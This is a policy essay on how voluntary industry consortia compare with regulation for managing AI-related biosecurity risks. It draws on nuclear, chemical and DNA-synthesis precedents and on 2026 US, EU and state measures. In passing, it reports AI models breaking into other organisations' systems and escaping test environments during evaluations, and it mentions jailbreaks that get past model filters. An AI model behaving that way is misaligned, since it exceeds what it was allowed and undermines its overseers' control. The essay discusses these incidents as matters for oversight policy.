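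Chemical companies were moving towards outside checks when the study appeared. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the research had directly helped improve the programme. He argues that effective schemes rely on pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

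### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

US nuclear operators built a much stricter scheme. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at one another's plants. Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it.

Utilities joined INPO because an accident at one nuclear plant could ruin them all. An industry executive told Claims Journal (2010) that "we sink or swim together". The main history of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, makes the same point in its title.

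INPO's teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each plant and grade it. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists five reasons for its success: the involvement of chief executives, a mission limited to nuclear safety, support from the industry, accountability, and independence from both the members and the regulator. The reports are confidential, but according to slides published by the think tank CSIS, a poor grade affects a company's insurance, and INPO can escalate an unresolved problem to the company's board. Pressure from INPO has led to changes of leadership and can lead to a shutdown.

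Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

A company that ignored its peers knew it might have to answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency that could close its plant. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The companies gave INPO authority to press their competitors for changes, but the NRC kept legal responsibility for overseeing plants, according to a description it published. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

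Members also save money. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Advice that prevents one is therefore valuable to the plant that receives it, like the private information in the example.

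The evidence for INPO's success is weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care, because every utility joined INPO and researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO. But INPO's inspections are clearly demanding. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that they are "way more intrusive" than anything his agency does.

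AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. King and Lenox point out that it had fewer members than Responsible Care, and that government regulation reduced competition among its members. An operator could usually teach another how to avoid shutdowns without losing customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by contrast, sell similar products to the same people. The economists Wolak and Taylor credit INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives, but caution that some of one industry's methods for controlling risk will not transfer to another.

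INPO also has trouble recruiting newcomers. Only one of the nine companies in a US government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined its programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, according to Camacho. Of the others, Oklo hoped to join soon, while Aalo Atomics wanted to know how the NRC would oversee small reactors before committing. A former NRC official said that new companies have not yet seen the benefits and tend to regard INPO as red tape. More may join, since INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early discussions with five. But a scheme that grew out of one frightening accident may mean less to people who founded their companies decades later.

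### Companies that make DNA to order

Biosecurity also has a long-running voluntary scheme, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Gene synthesis companies make DNA to a customer's specification, and scientists can order it online. In 2006, a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, which drew attention to how little these companies checked. Five of them formed the IGSC in 2009: Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GeneArt, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies.

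Members follow a common protocol. According to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, they compare the complete sequence of every gene ordered with a regulated-pathogen database that the consortium developed. They also check who the customer is. They supply genes from regulated pathogens only to laboratories that do legitimate research, and refuse any order whose closest match is the smallpox virus.

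*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how voluntary screening developed into proposals for law. Synthesis companies began screening partly because they worried about misuse and partly to protect their reputations and prepare for regulation. The consortium then agreed on how close a match should raise concern, when to refer an order for further review, and what records to keep. Hopkins explains that this shared protocol was meant to reduce "venue shopping", in which a buyer goes from supplier to supplier looking for one that does not screen.

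The consortium's share of the market is uncertain. When the consortium was founded, GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported that the five member companies made 80% of all synthesised genes. By 2022, the consortium had 23 members, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Yet Yassif, a biosecurity specialist formerly at NTI, also puts the members' share of the global DNA synthesis market at 80%. Either the market outside the consortium grew as fast as its membership, or people have kept repeating an old figure.

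Yassif infers that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. The estimate is rough because market share may measure sales instead of orders, and a supplier can screen without belonging to the consortium. Even a more accurate figure would not show how much protection the consortium gives. Covering 80% of the market would stop most dangerous orders if buyers chose suppliers at random, but someone planning an attack would look for a supplier in the other 20%.

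Non-members have an incentive to stay out. Screening takes staff and software, and following up on a suspicious order can delay a sale. A supplier that does none of this saves money but still benefits if the consortium prevents a disaster that would have damaged the whole industry.

The consortium also shares a weakness with Responsible Care. To join, a supplier must show that it can screen, but EBRC found that no later test was required. A member could let its system fall out of date without its customers or competitors knowing.

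### Repairing a shared weakness

In late 2023, two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, found a weakness in the software that suppliers use for screening. They could not publish it right away, because anyone could then have exploited it before the suppliers had a defence. But no single company could fix it, because suppliers use several screening tools.

Microsoft therefore worked in confidence for ten months with DNA suppliers, makers of screening tools and biosecurity organisations. It borrowed its approach from computer security, where researchers who find an unknown flaw normally keep it secret until a fix is ready. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the group distributed the fix to suppliers around the world.

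*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) presented the results in the journal Science in October 2025. Twelve people wrote it, including James Diggans of the supplier Twist Bioscience, who now chairs the gene synthesis consortium's board, and Kevin Flyangolts, who founded the screening company Aclid.

The group also had to decide how much to reveal. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full publication so that others could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted to hold more back. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they settled on the following arrangement:

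- The group published nothing until suppliers had widely adopted the repair.
- It sorted the data and software into tiers according to how hazardous they were.
- The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the restricted material. Scientists who want it must give their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.
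- Scientists whom the committee approves sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms.
- IBBIS can release material when the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the system permanently. Such arrangements often fail because nobody wants to keep paying for them after the paper has come out, and the endowment removes that problem.

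*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that, after the repair, the tools detected an average of 97% of the test sequences that computer analysis had rated as more likely to be functional. Before the repair, some of the tools could not detect these sequences reliably. The result is impressive for ten months' work, but individual tools could still perform worse than the average, and a computer rating does not prove what a sequence would do in a laboratory. The repair also makes no difference at suppliers that do not screen orders.

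The parties had good reasons to cooperate. Each toolmaker learned how its own product failed and how to fix it, which was worth more than the staff time it gave. Nobody had to withdraw a product or lose a sale. The group was small enough to keep a secret, and a scandal at one supplier would have hurt the others. These conditions are nearly ideal for voluntary work, so the project shows what companies can do when safety is in their own interest. It provides little evidence of what they would do if a repair meant closing a profitable business for six months.

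### Asking for a law

By 2026, members of the voluntary system were asking the US Congress to replace it with a legal requirement. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised an open letter making this request, published on 3 June. A US government commission on biotechnology counted 69 signatories that week (NSCEB, 2026), and more people signed later.

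The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta. The heads of two suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed, as did Diggans.

The letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) asks Congress to make suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids screen orders, verify customers and keep records. Companies that sell machines for making DNA would have similar duties. The records would let investigators trace a threat that got past screening, including one in which no single order looked suspicious. The letter calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed", but warns that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from making biological weapons. Three weeks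 later, Senator Jon Ossoff quoted this warning in a letter to the White House science office (Ossoff, 2026).

The example of the five firms explains why the DNA suppliers support a legal requirement to screen. If a law makes all five firms pay, each comes out 2 ahead, so they can be persuaded without private information. Twist and Ansa already pay for screening, so a requirement would cost them little and end the advantage of competitors that don't.

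*AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presents the letter as a truce between fierce competitors. But the AI companies gave up very little by signing, because the law they asked for would bind DNA suppliers, not AI developers. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they would welcome costly rules for themselves. This does not make the request wrong, as biosecurity experts had wanted better screening since long before current AI models existed.

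Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which established suppliers would shape the rules to suit themselves, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would help prevent it. The risk depends largely on how Congress writes the law. A requirement to use the consortium's own protocol would favour its members, while a requirement to pass an independent screening test would let any competent supplier compete.

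US policy on nucleic acid screening has changed several times. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how government and industry reacted after scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002. The government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and the Biden administration later made screening a condition of federal research funding. According to Epstein and colleagues, an order from President Trump in mid-2025 overturned this requirement and left the next step uncertain.

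The government's new DNA screening policy covers scientists with federal grants, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend it. The current policy affects many respectable laboratories, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. A law covering every supplier that sells in the United States would reach much further. Hopkins expects it could also lead foreign companies to screen, because they would not want to lose American customers.

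### AI developers outside the club

The Frontier Model Forum faces a form of venue shopping. When a member's model refuses a request, the user can try a model from a company outside the Forum. Members that tighten their safeguards or delay a release may also lose customers to those companies.

Universities and research institutes make many biological AI models, but they do not qualify as members of the Forum. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, reports on a RAND study led by Steph Guerra. Guerra worries more about open-source biological tools and data than about those that drug companies own, because the companies already restrict access.

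Makers of open-weight models also have less to gain from joining, because they cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. A company that runs its model on its own computers can use a warning about a jailbreak to repair its filters the same day. If the private information in the example were worth 0.5 to an open-weight developer instead of 2.5, paying 3 would return only 1.5, and the developer would stay out.

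To attract these developers, a consortium would have to offer help that they can use before release. It could run private tests or share ways of removing dangerous material from training data, a step ESM3's developers took with their protein model. A small laboratory that could not afford a team of virologists might value this help highly. But a test is useful only if the developer is willing to hold back a model that fails, and a company in a race loses ground to its competitors when it delays a release.

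Outsiders may also respond to attention. If King and Lenox are right about why non-members in the chemical industry improved faster, evaluators could help by publishing results for members' and non-members' models side by side. They can test open-weight models without permission. Insurers and large customers could then ask every developer for the same results, much as nuclear insurers use INPO's grades. This would influence companies that sell to hospitals and banks, but would have little effect on an anonymous group that removes a model's safeguards and posts the altered copy online.

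Guerra suggests restricting the data instead, with tiers of access so that legitimate scientists can still use the material most open to misuse. This could stop some dangerous models from being built, but it could also slow research, and it cannot recall data or models people already have.

For models that anyone can download, the most dependable safeguards are those that work regardless of which model a person uses. DNA screening is one, because suppliers check an order the same way whether the customer planned it with Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook. Screening cannot stop an attack that doesn't require ordering DNA. When an attack does require it, a single careless supplier can fill an order that all the others would refuse, and after 17 years of voluntary agreement some suppliers still have not joined.

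## How a consortium differs from regulation

A supplier that sells DNA without screening orders is not breaking the gene synthesis consortium's rules, because it never agreed to them. Only regulation can reach a company like that. Six features set regulation apart from voluntary cooperation:

1. **Legal mandate.** A law gives a public body a task and the powers to carry it out.
2. **Coverage of non-volunteers.** The rules apply to every company of a certain kind, including those that object.
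3. **Right to information.** The body can demand documents and answers.
4. **Power over release.** The body can stop a product or set conditions for selling it.
5. **Penalties.** A company that breaks the rules loses money or something else it values.
6. **Right of appeal.** A company can ask an independent court to overturn a decision.

The right of appeal protects companies more than the public, but it also makes regulation predictable, because officials who may have to defend a decision in court need evidence and a rule to support it.

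| | NIST consortium | Frontier Model Forum | NTI working group | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | To do joint research | None | None | To test by agreement | To enforce the AI Act |
| Covers non-volunteers | No | No | No | No | Yes, if they offer a general-purpose model in the EU |
| Right to information | What members agree to share | What members agree to share | None; public information only | What each agreement provides | Yes |
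| Power over release | None | None | None | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Penalties | Loss of membership at most | Loss of membership at most | Loss of an invitation at most | None | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Right of appeal | No binding decisions to appeal | No binding decisions to appeal | No binding decisions to appeal | No binding decisions to appeal | EU courts |

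CAISI is a government agency with agreements to test five companies' unreleased models, but by these measures it is closer to the Frontier Model Forum than to the AI Office.

### One finding, five bodies

Suppose an American developer is three weeks from releasing a model. In a trial with harmless materials, 15 of 50 novices who used the model completed a difficult laboratory step, compared with 5 of 50 who had only the internet. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred trials. The same step matters in making a dangerous virus. An outside evaluator has also found a way to word requests that gets past the model's filters. Only the developer and the evaluator know about the trial result and the filter bypass.

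The developer could ask the NIST consortium's chemical and biological group whether the harmless step was a fair stand-in for the dangerous one, and whether 50 people in each arm of the trial were enough. It could not safely reveal the wording to the group, which may include dozens of organisations. The advice would improve the next trial but would probably come too late for this release.

If the developer is a member, the Frontier Model Forum could spread the warning. The other five companies could test the wording on their own models within days and repair their filters. They could not make the developer delay the release, and competition law would make them nervous about even discussing the date.

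The NTI working group could not hear about the finding, because its participants may discuss only public information. If the developer later published the trial, Chinese and Western evaluators could discuss whether it supported the developer's conclusion.

CAISI might already have the model. Its testers could examine a version without safeguards and ask weapons scientists from other agencies how much the step matters. Three weeks is too short to repeat a trial with volunteers, so they would have to rely on automated tests and expert judgement. CAISI could advise the developer to delay and warn other parts of the government, but it could not order a delay.

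The EU AI Office could demand the results, evaluate the model itself or through contractors, and require better safeguards. As a last resort, it could keep the model off the European market. But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, so the Office's authority over an unreleased model is less certain. The developer could also launch in the United States first.

If the developer tells nobody and persuades the evaluator to keep quiet, the three voluntary groups learn nothing. CAISI might find the problem if it had the model and ran the right test. The AI Office could demand the results, but it would first need a reason to ask, which an employee could supply. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a confidential channel through which people who work with AI providers can report suspected violations to the Office.

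If the developer published the model's weights, the AI Office could order it to stop distributing the model, but even the AI Office could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

### The White House accord

Several American arrangements fall between a consortium and a regulator. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed one of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI. The accord includes Nvidia and SpaceX, which are outside the Frontier Model Forum, but not the Forum members Amazon and Microsoft.

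As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and deployment, including biological, chemical and cyber risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
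- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they promised. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

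The order of these steps is odd, because each auditor could arrive a month before there are standards to audit against. An auditor might spend that month helping the company write the standards, which would make it a poor judge of them later. The companies have also set no deadline for the auditors' work.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord therefore has none of the six features of regulation. Public dates still help, because journalists can ask on 1 January which companies have hired an auditor. A missed promise could also be embarrassing, since 73% of Americans in a September poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary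 safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they do, the accord could grow into another consortium of frontier developers, doing much the same work as the Forum. It could also become a step towards law, because the text states that codifying the measures may eventually make sense. Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

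The administration's AI task force has asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risks, with biosecurity as one of three subjects, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until mid-February to work out how the government should respond to AI.

### Early access, by invitation

The accord followed an earlier attempt at voluntary oversight, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to create a classified benchmark of models' cyberattack and defence abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also directs officials to set up a voluntary framework through which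 developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order rules out mandatory licensing and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the model in the thought experiment could help novices with a virus and still fall outside the framework if it was unremarkable at hacking. CAISI's agreements cover biology, so the government might still catch the danger, but it would depend on a different promise from the developer.

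The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

Some observers nevertheless see the order as a first step toward mandatory oversight. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark to build on. This is probably right for cyber risks. For biology, the government would first need to develop its own benchmark, which is harder to do well because no test covers the whole route from a question to a weapon.

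### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government showed that it could act without a developer's consent. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone, and restored access around the end of the month.

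The legal basis was export control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The essay finds the legal backing novel and uncertain, for several reasons:

- The rule that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a set of countries that includes China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.
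- Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, and never sees the model's weights or code.
- The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The rules do not count releasing compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. This would count against Commerce if it argued that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the letter.

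The essay also mentions a theory that each answer could count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. Commerce did not use this argument, which might work better for a model that gave detailed help with a controlled pathogen than for general access to a chatbot, although officials would have to identify the specific answers and items.

OpenAI changed its plans two weeks later. At the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner repeated the charge of de facto licensing in a legal journal. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the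 administration had still not published its framework in October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Conner's description is fair about power over release, since one company lost access to its market and another waited for permission. But a normal licensing system also has published criteria, an application process and a decision that the applicant can challenge. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the American version "opaque" and "almost vibes-based". Transformer criticises the withdrawal of the two models because no formal testing or agreed threshold preceded it, and because customers had already come to rely on the models.

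According to Transformer, Amazon's report of a jailbreak apparently prompted the decision. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, whose members are supposed to warn one another about jailbreaks. It is not public whether Amazon also used that channel. If companies come to believe that a warning can take a competitor's product off the market, some will share less and others may share too eagerly.

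Critics on the left and right worry that a president could use approval as leverage. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a government able to block a launch could extract concessions from developers. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review. Just Security adds that a mandatory permit system would need authority from an existing statute or a new one.

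Conner's proposal makes sense for biological risks. The administration has already shown it will intervene when alarmed, so refusing to write a law would leave that power in place without the safeguards.

### Europe's law and its voluntary code

The European Union has the fullest version of all six features. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and different parts apply from different dates:

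| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and rules on labelling AI-generated content |
| December 2027 | Rules for certain high-risk uses of AI, after a postponement |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, after a postponement |

The postponements, which Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports, do not affect the rules for frontier models.

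The EU AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce any systemic risk their general-purpose models pose, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet this requirement. Contractors, such as the FAR.AI-led group, help the AI Office check whether a company's claims are true.

The Code also affects companies that refuse to sign it. They can meet their duties another way, but the Commission uses the Code to help judge whether that alternative is good enough, as GovAI explains. Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025 but still has to comply with the Act.

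The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models do not normally cover specialised biological models. Biological models also tend to be much smaller. Training the protein model ESM3 took about 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the Act's threshold. An open consortium that writes tests for biological models could therefore be useful even in Europe.

GovAI's October 2026 study of how the Act handles biological risks found three problems, one of which is developers' patchy attention to trusted-access programmes. The other two limit what the AI Office can learn from the reports it receives:

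- **Companies' results are hard to compare.** Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time with the internet, 20% with last year's model and 30% with a new one. One company could report that its new model triples the success rate, and another that the same model raises it by half. Both would be correct.
- **The AI Office sees little of what happens after a finding.** It has limited information about how companies monitor new biological risks, who inside a company hears about them, and what the company then does.

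GovAI makes nine recommendations and prioritizes five: companies should evaluate trusted-access versions, set up monitoring and incident reporting after release, report how well safeguards resist misuse, link each capability threshold to a named response, and report uplift in a standard format. Some of the nine also depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code. The study shows that a right to demand information is much less useful if each company can choose its own terms for answering.

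### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the right to enforce them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. More than 30 providers received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The Office aimed the copyright questions particularly at companies that had skipped its voluntary talks.

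The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office judged the material insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. A consortium such as the Forum cannot compel disclosure, so a member that found another member's account incomplete could only ask again.

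*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. This matters for biosecurity because some of the most worrying findings will come from tests that companies run before anyone in Europe can use a model.

A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). This threat probably matters more than the fines, which have a maximum of 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. If the company expected a one-in-five chance of paying the full amount, the expected cost would be €60 million. It might accept that to avoid a delay that would cost it €200 million in sales,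 but it would think harder about losing the European market.

The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If it sent requests to 30 companies, it had little more than one person for each, even before counting the work of testing models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of one of the break-ins from a company's blog post (高). The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of independent experts, whose leaders attended a meeting of the Act's advisory forum in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

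### California and New York

American states have passed laws that are narrower than Europe's. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model and protect employees who raise concerns. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

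New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

Both laws apply to companies that never volunteered and carry penalties, but neither would let the state stop the release in the thought experiment. California would require a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessment with the model, though the company could leave out details to protect trade secrets or public safety. The worrying trial would probably not count as an incident, because the definition mostly covers harm or loss of control that has already happened.

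In December 2025, President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an order that threatens some federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome. The order also tells the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when a state rule that makes developers change a model's truthful answers might count as deceptive. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that such an FTC policy would not override state law, and that the legality of withholding money depends on the statute behind each programme. A presidential order cannot repeal a state's law, so companies still have to comply unless Congress or a court decides otherwise.

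### What each does better

Supporters of consortia usually argue that they are faster than regulators, know more and can change their methods easily. The last argument is the strongest. In the two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement, leading models overtook experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. A law that had named this test as the measure of biological danger would have been out of date before anyone enforced it. A consortium can replace a test as soon as its members agree on a better one.

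Consortia are also better informed than regulators, at least about the technology. A regulator can hire specialists, but it will rarely know as much about a model as the company that built it.

The claim about speed is weaker. Companies can now exchange a jailbreak within days, but lawyers and experts took about a year to settle the agreement that allows this. The NIST consortium was publicly quiet for most of 20 months, while the Commerce Department removed two models from the market with a single letter. Governments can act quickly when they already have a power and are willing to use it, though in that case acting quickly left the criteria unclear.

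Law has an advantage over a consortium when a company would rather not cooperate. It covers developers that never joined the consortium, and it can require companies to answer embarrassing questions. The legal research group LawAI argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient, and calls for mandatory incident reporting and the power to investigate. LawAI was writing about models that escaped their test environments, but its argument applies at least as well to biology, where a near miss may leave no victim to complain.

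Regulation can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Suppose a law required extra safeguards whenever a trial showed that a model doubled novices' success rate at a dangerous task. A company could avoid the requirement by not running the trial. Lawmakers can prevent this by making the trial compulsory too, but then they have to specify what counts as a proper trial, and they need help from the people who design such tests to do that.

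### Deciding in advance what a finding should trigger

None of these arrangements settles what should happen when a test gives a worrying result. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) objects that the White House accord leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to require action. He proposes pairing specific, observable triggers with specific actions before a crisis starts.

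Panjabi's model is a 2023 decision about H5N1 bird flu, which had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. Officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. Hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases, so Panjabi advised against alerting the president. The agreed trigger helped officials avoid both ignoring a pandemic and spending billions on a false alarm.

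For AI, he suggests watching for three things:

| Trigger | Measure he pairs with it |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Biological design tools carry watermarks and tracing |
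| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | DNA suppliers, remote laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers screen more widely |

The triggers are well chosen because they concern what people can do in a laboratory, not just what a model can answer. The measures fit less well, because most are ways of noticing a trigger or preparing for one, and a government would want them in place beforehand. Panjabi's list does not cover what should happen to a model that has already met a trigger.

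A fuller rule might apply when an approved trial showed that a model at least doubled novices' success on an agreed task. The developer would then have to inform the regulator within three days, limit the model to vetted users, and repeat the test after improving its safeguards. The regulator could lift or extend the limit, and the developer could appeal. Random variation can leave even a large trial with a wide margin of error, so the rule would also need a second, lower trigger that required more testing instead of restrictions.

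Consortia could supply the task and the trial design for such a rule. They should not decide the consequence alone, because the companies that a restriction would burden also have the most influence in several consortia.

### Licensing the auditors

Governments could also regulate the auditors who check models. Under the White House accord, each company picks its own auditor, and the government sets no qualifications. In a licensing system, a public agency would decide what an auditor must know, how it must protect dangerous information and which financial ties are unacceptable. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor, and the agency could withdraw an auditor's licence for careless or lenient work.

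Licensing private evaluators would give them some public authority without requiring the government to hire hundreds of specialists. It would also set a minimum standard that every evaluator had to meet. To keep companies from picking the most lenient licensed evaluator, the licensing agency could assign evaluators itself or make companies change them every few years.

Licensing is harder in biology because few organisations can test whether a frontier model helps users work with pathogens, and one of them, SecureBio, already works for OpenAI, CAISI and the European Commission. Strict rules on conflicts of interest could therefore leave almost nobody eligible, while loose ones would achieve little. A sensible first step would be to license evaluators for particular kinds of work, so that a small virology group would not also need expertise in cyberattacks.

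The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found would also certify auditors. The companies could set it up sooner than Congress could pass a law, but they would then control who is certified to audit them. Congress could solve this by recognising the authority only if people independent of the companies decided who qualified. The nuclear industry has a somewhat similar arrangement, in which its own inspectors work alongside a government regulator.

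### From shared methods to legal duties

Regulators depend on consortia because a legal duty to "assess" a risk means little until someone has worked out how to do it. The European Commission is paying a consortium to develop the threat models, thresholds and tests that its AI Office will use. The NIST consortium's draft standards could reach contracts or regulations more slowly, after going through a private standards body. If the AI Office added STREAM's reporting criteria to its guidance, that would resolve much of GovAI's complaint that companies' results are hard to compare.

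Consortia, in turn, depend on law. Legal protection for trade secrets makes it safer to share them, and clear competition rules tell rivals what they may discuss. A credible threat of regulation also gives companies a reason to stay in a demanding scheme, as US nuclear operators have done. AI developers now face such a threat in Europe. In the United States, the government has intervened forcefully without publishing its rules, so developers have reason to please officials but little guidance on which safety work would satisfy them.

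A regulator that adopts a consortium's method also adopts the choices the consortium made in designing it. The Forum's taxonomy of biological tests is mostly technical, and the AI Office could use it with few changes. But the Forum's disclosure tiers affect how much the public learns about models built by the Forum's own members. A regulator that borrowed them should write its own definition of what a company may keep confidential.
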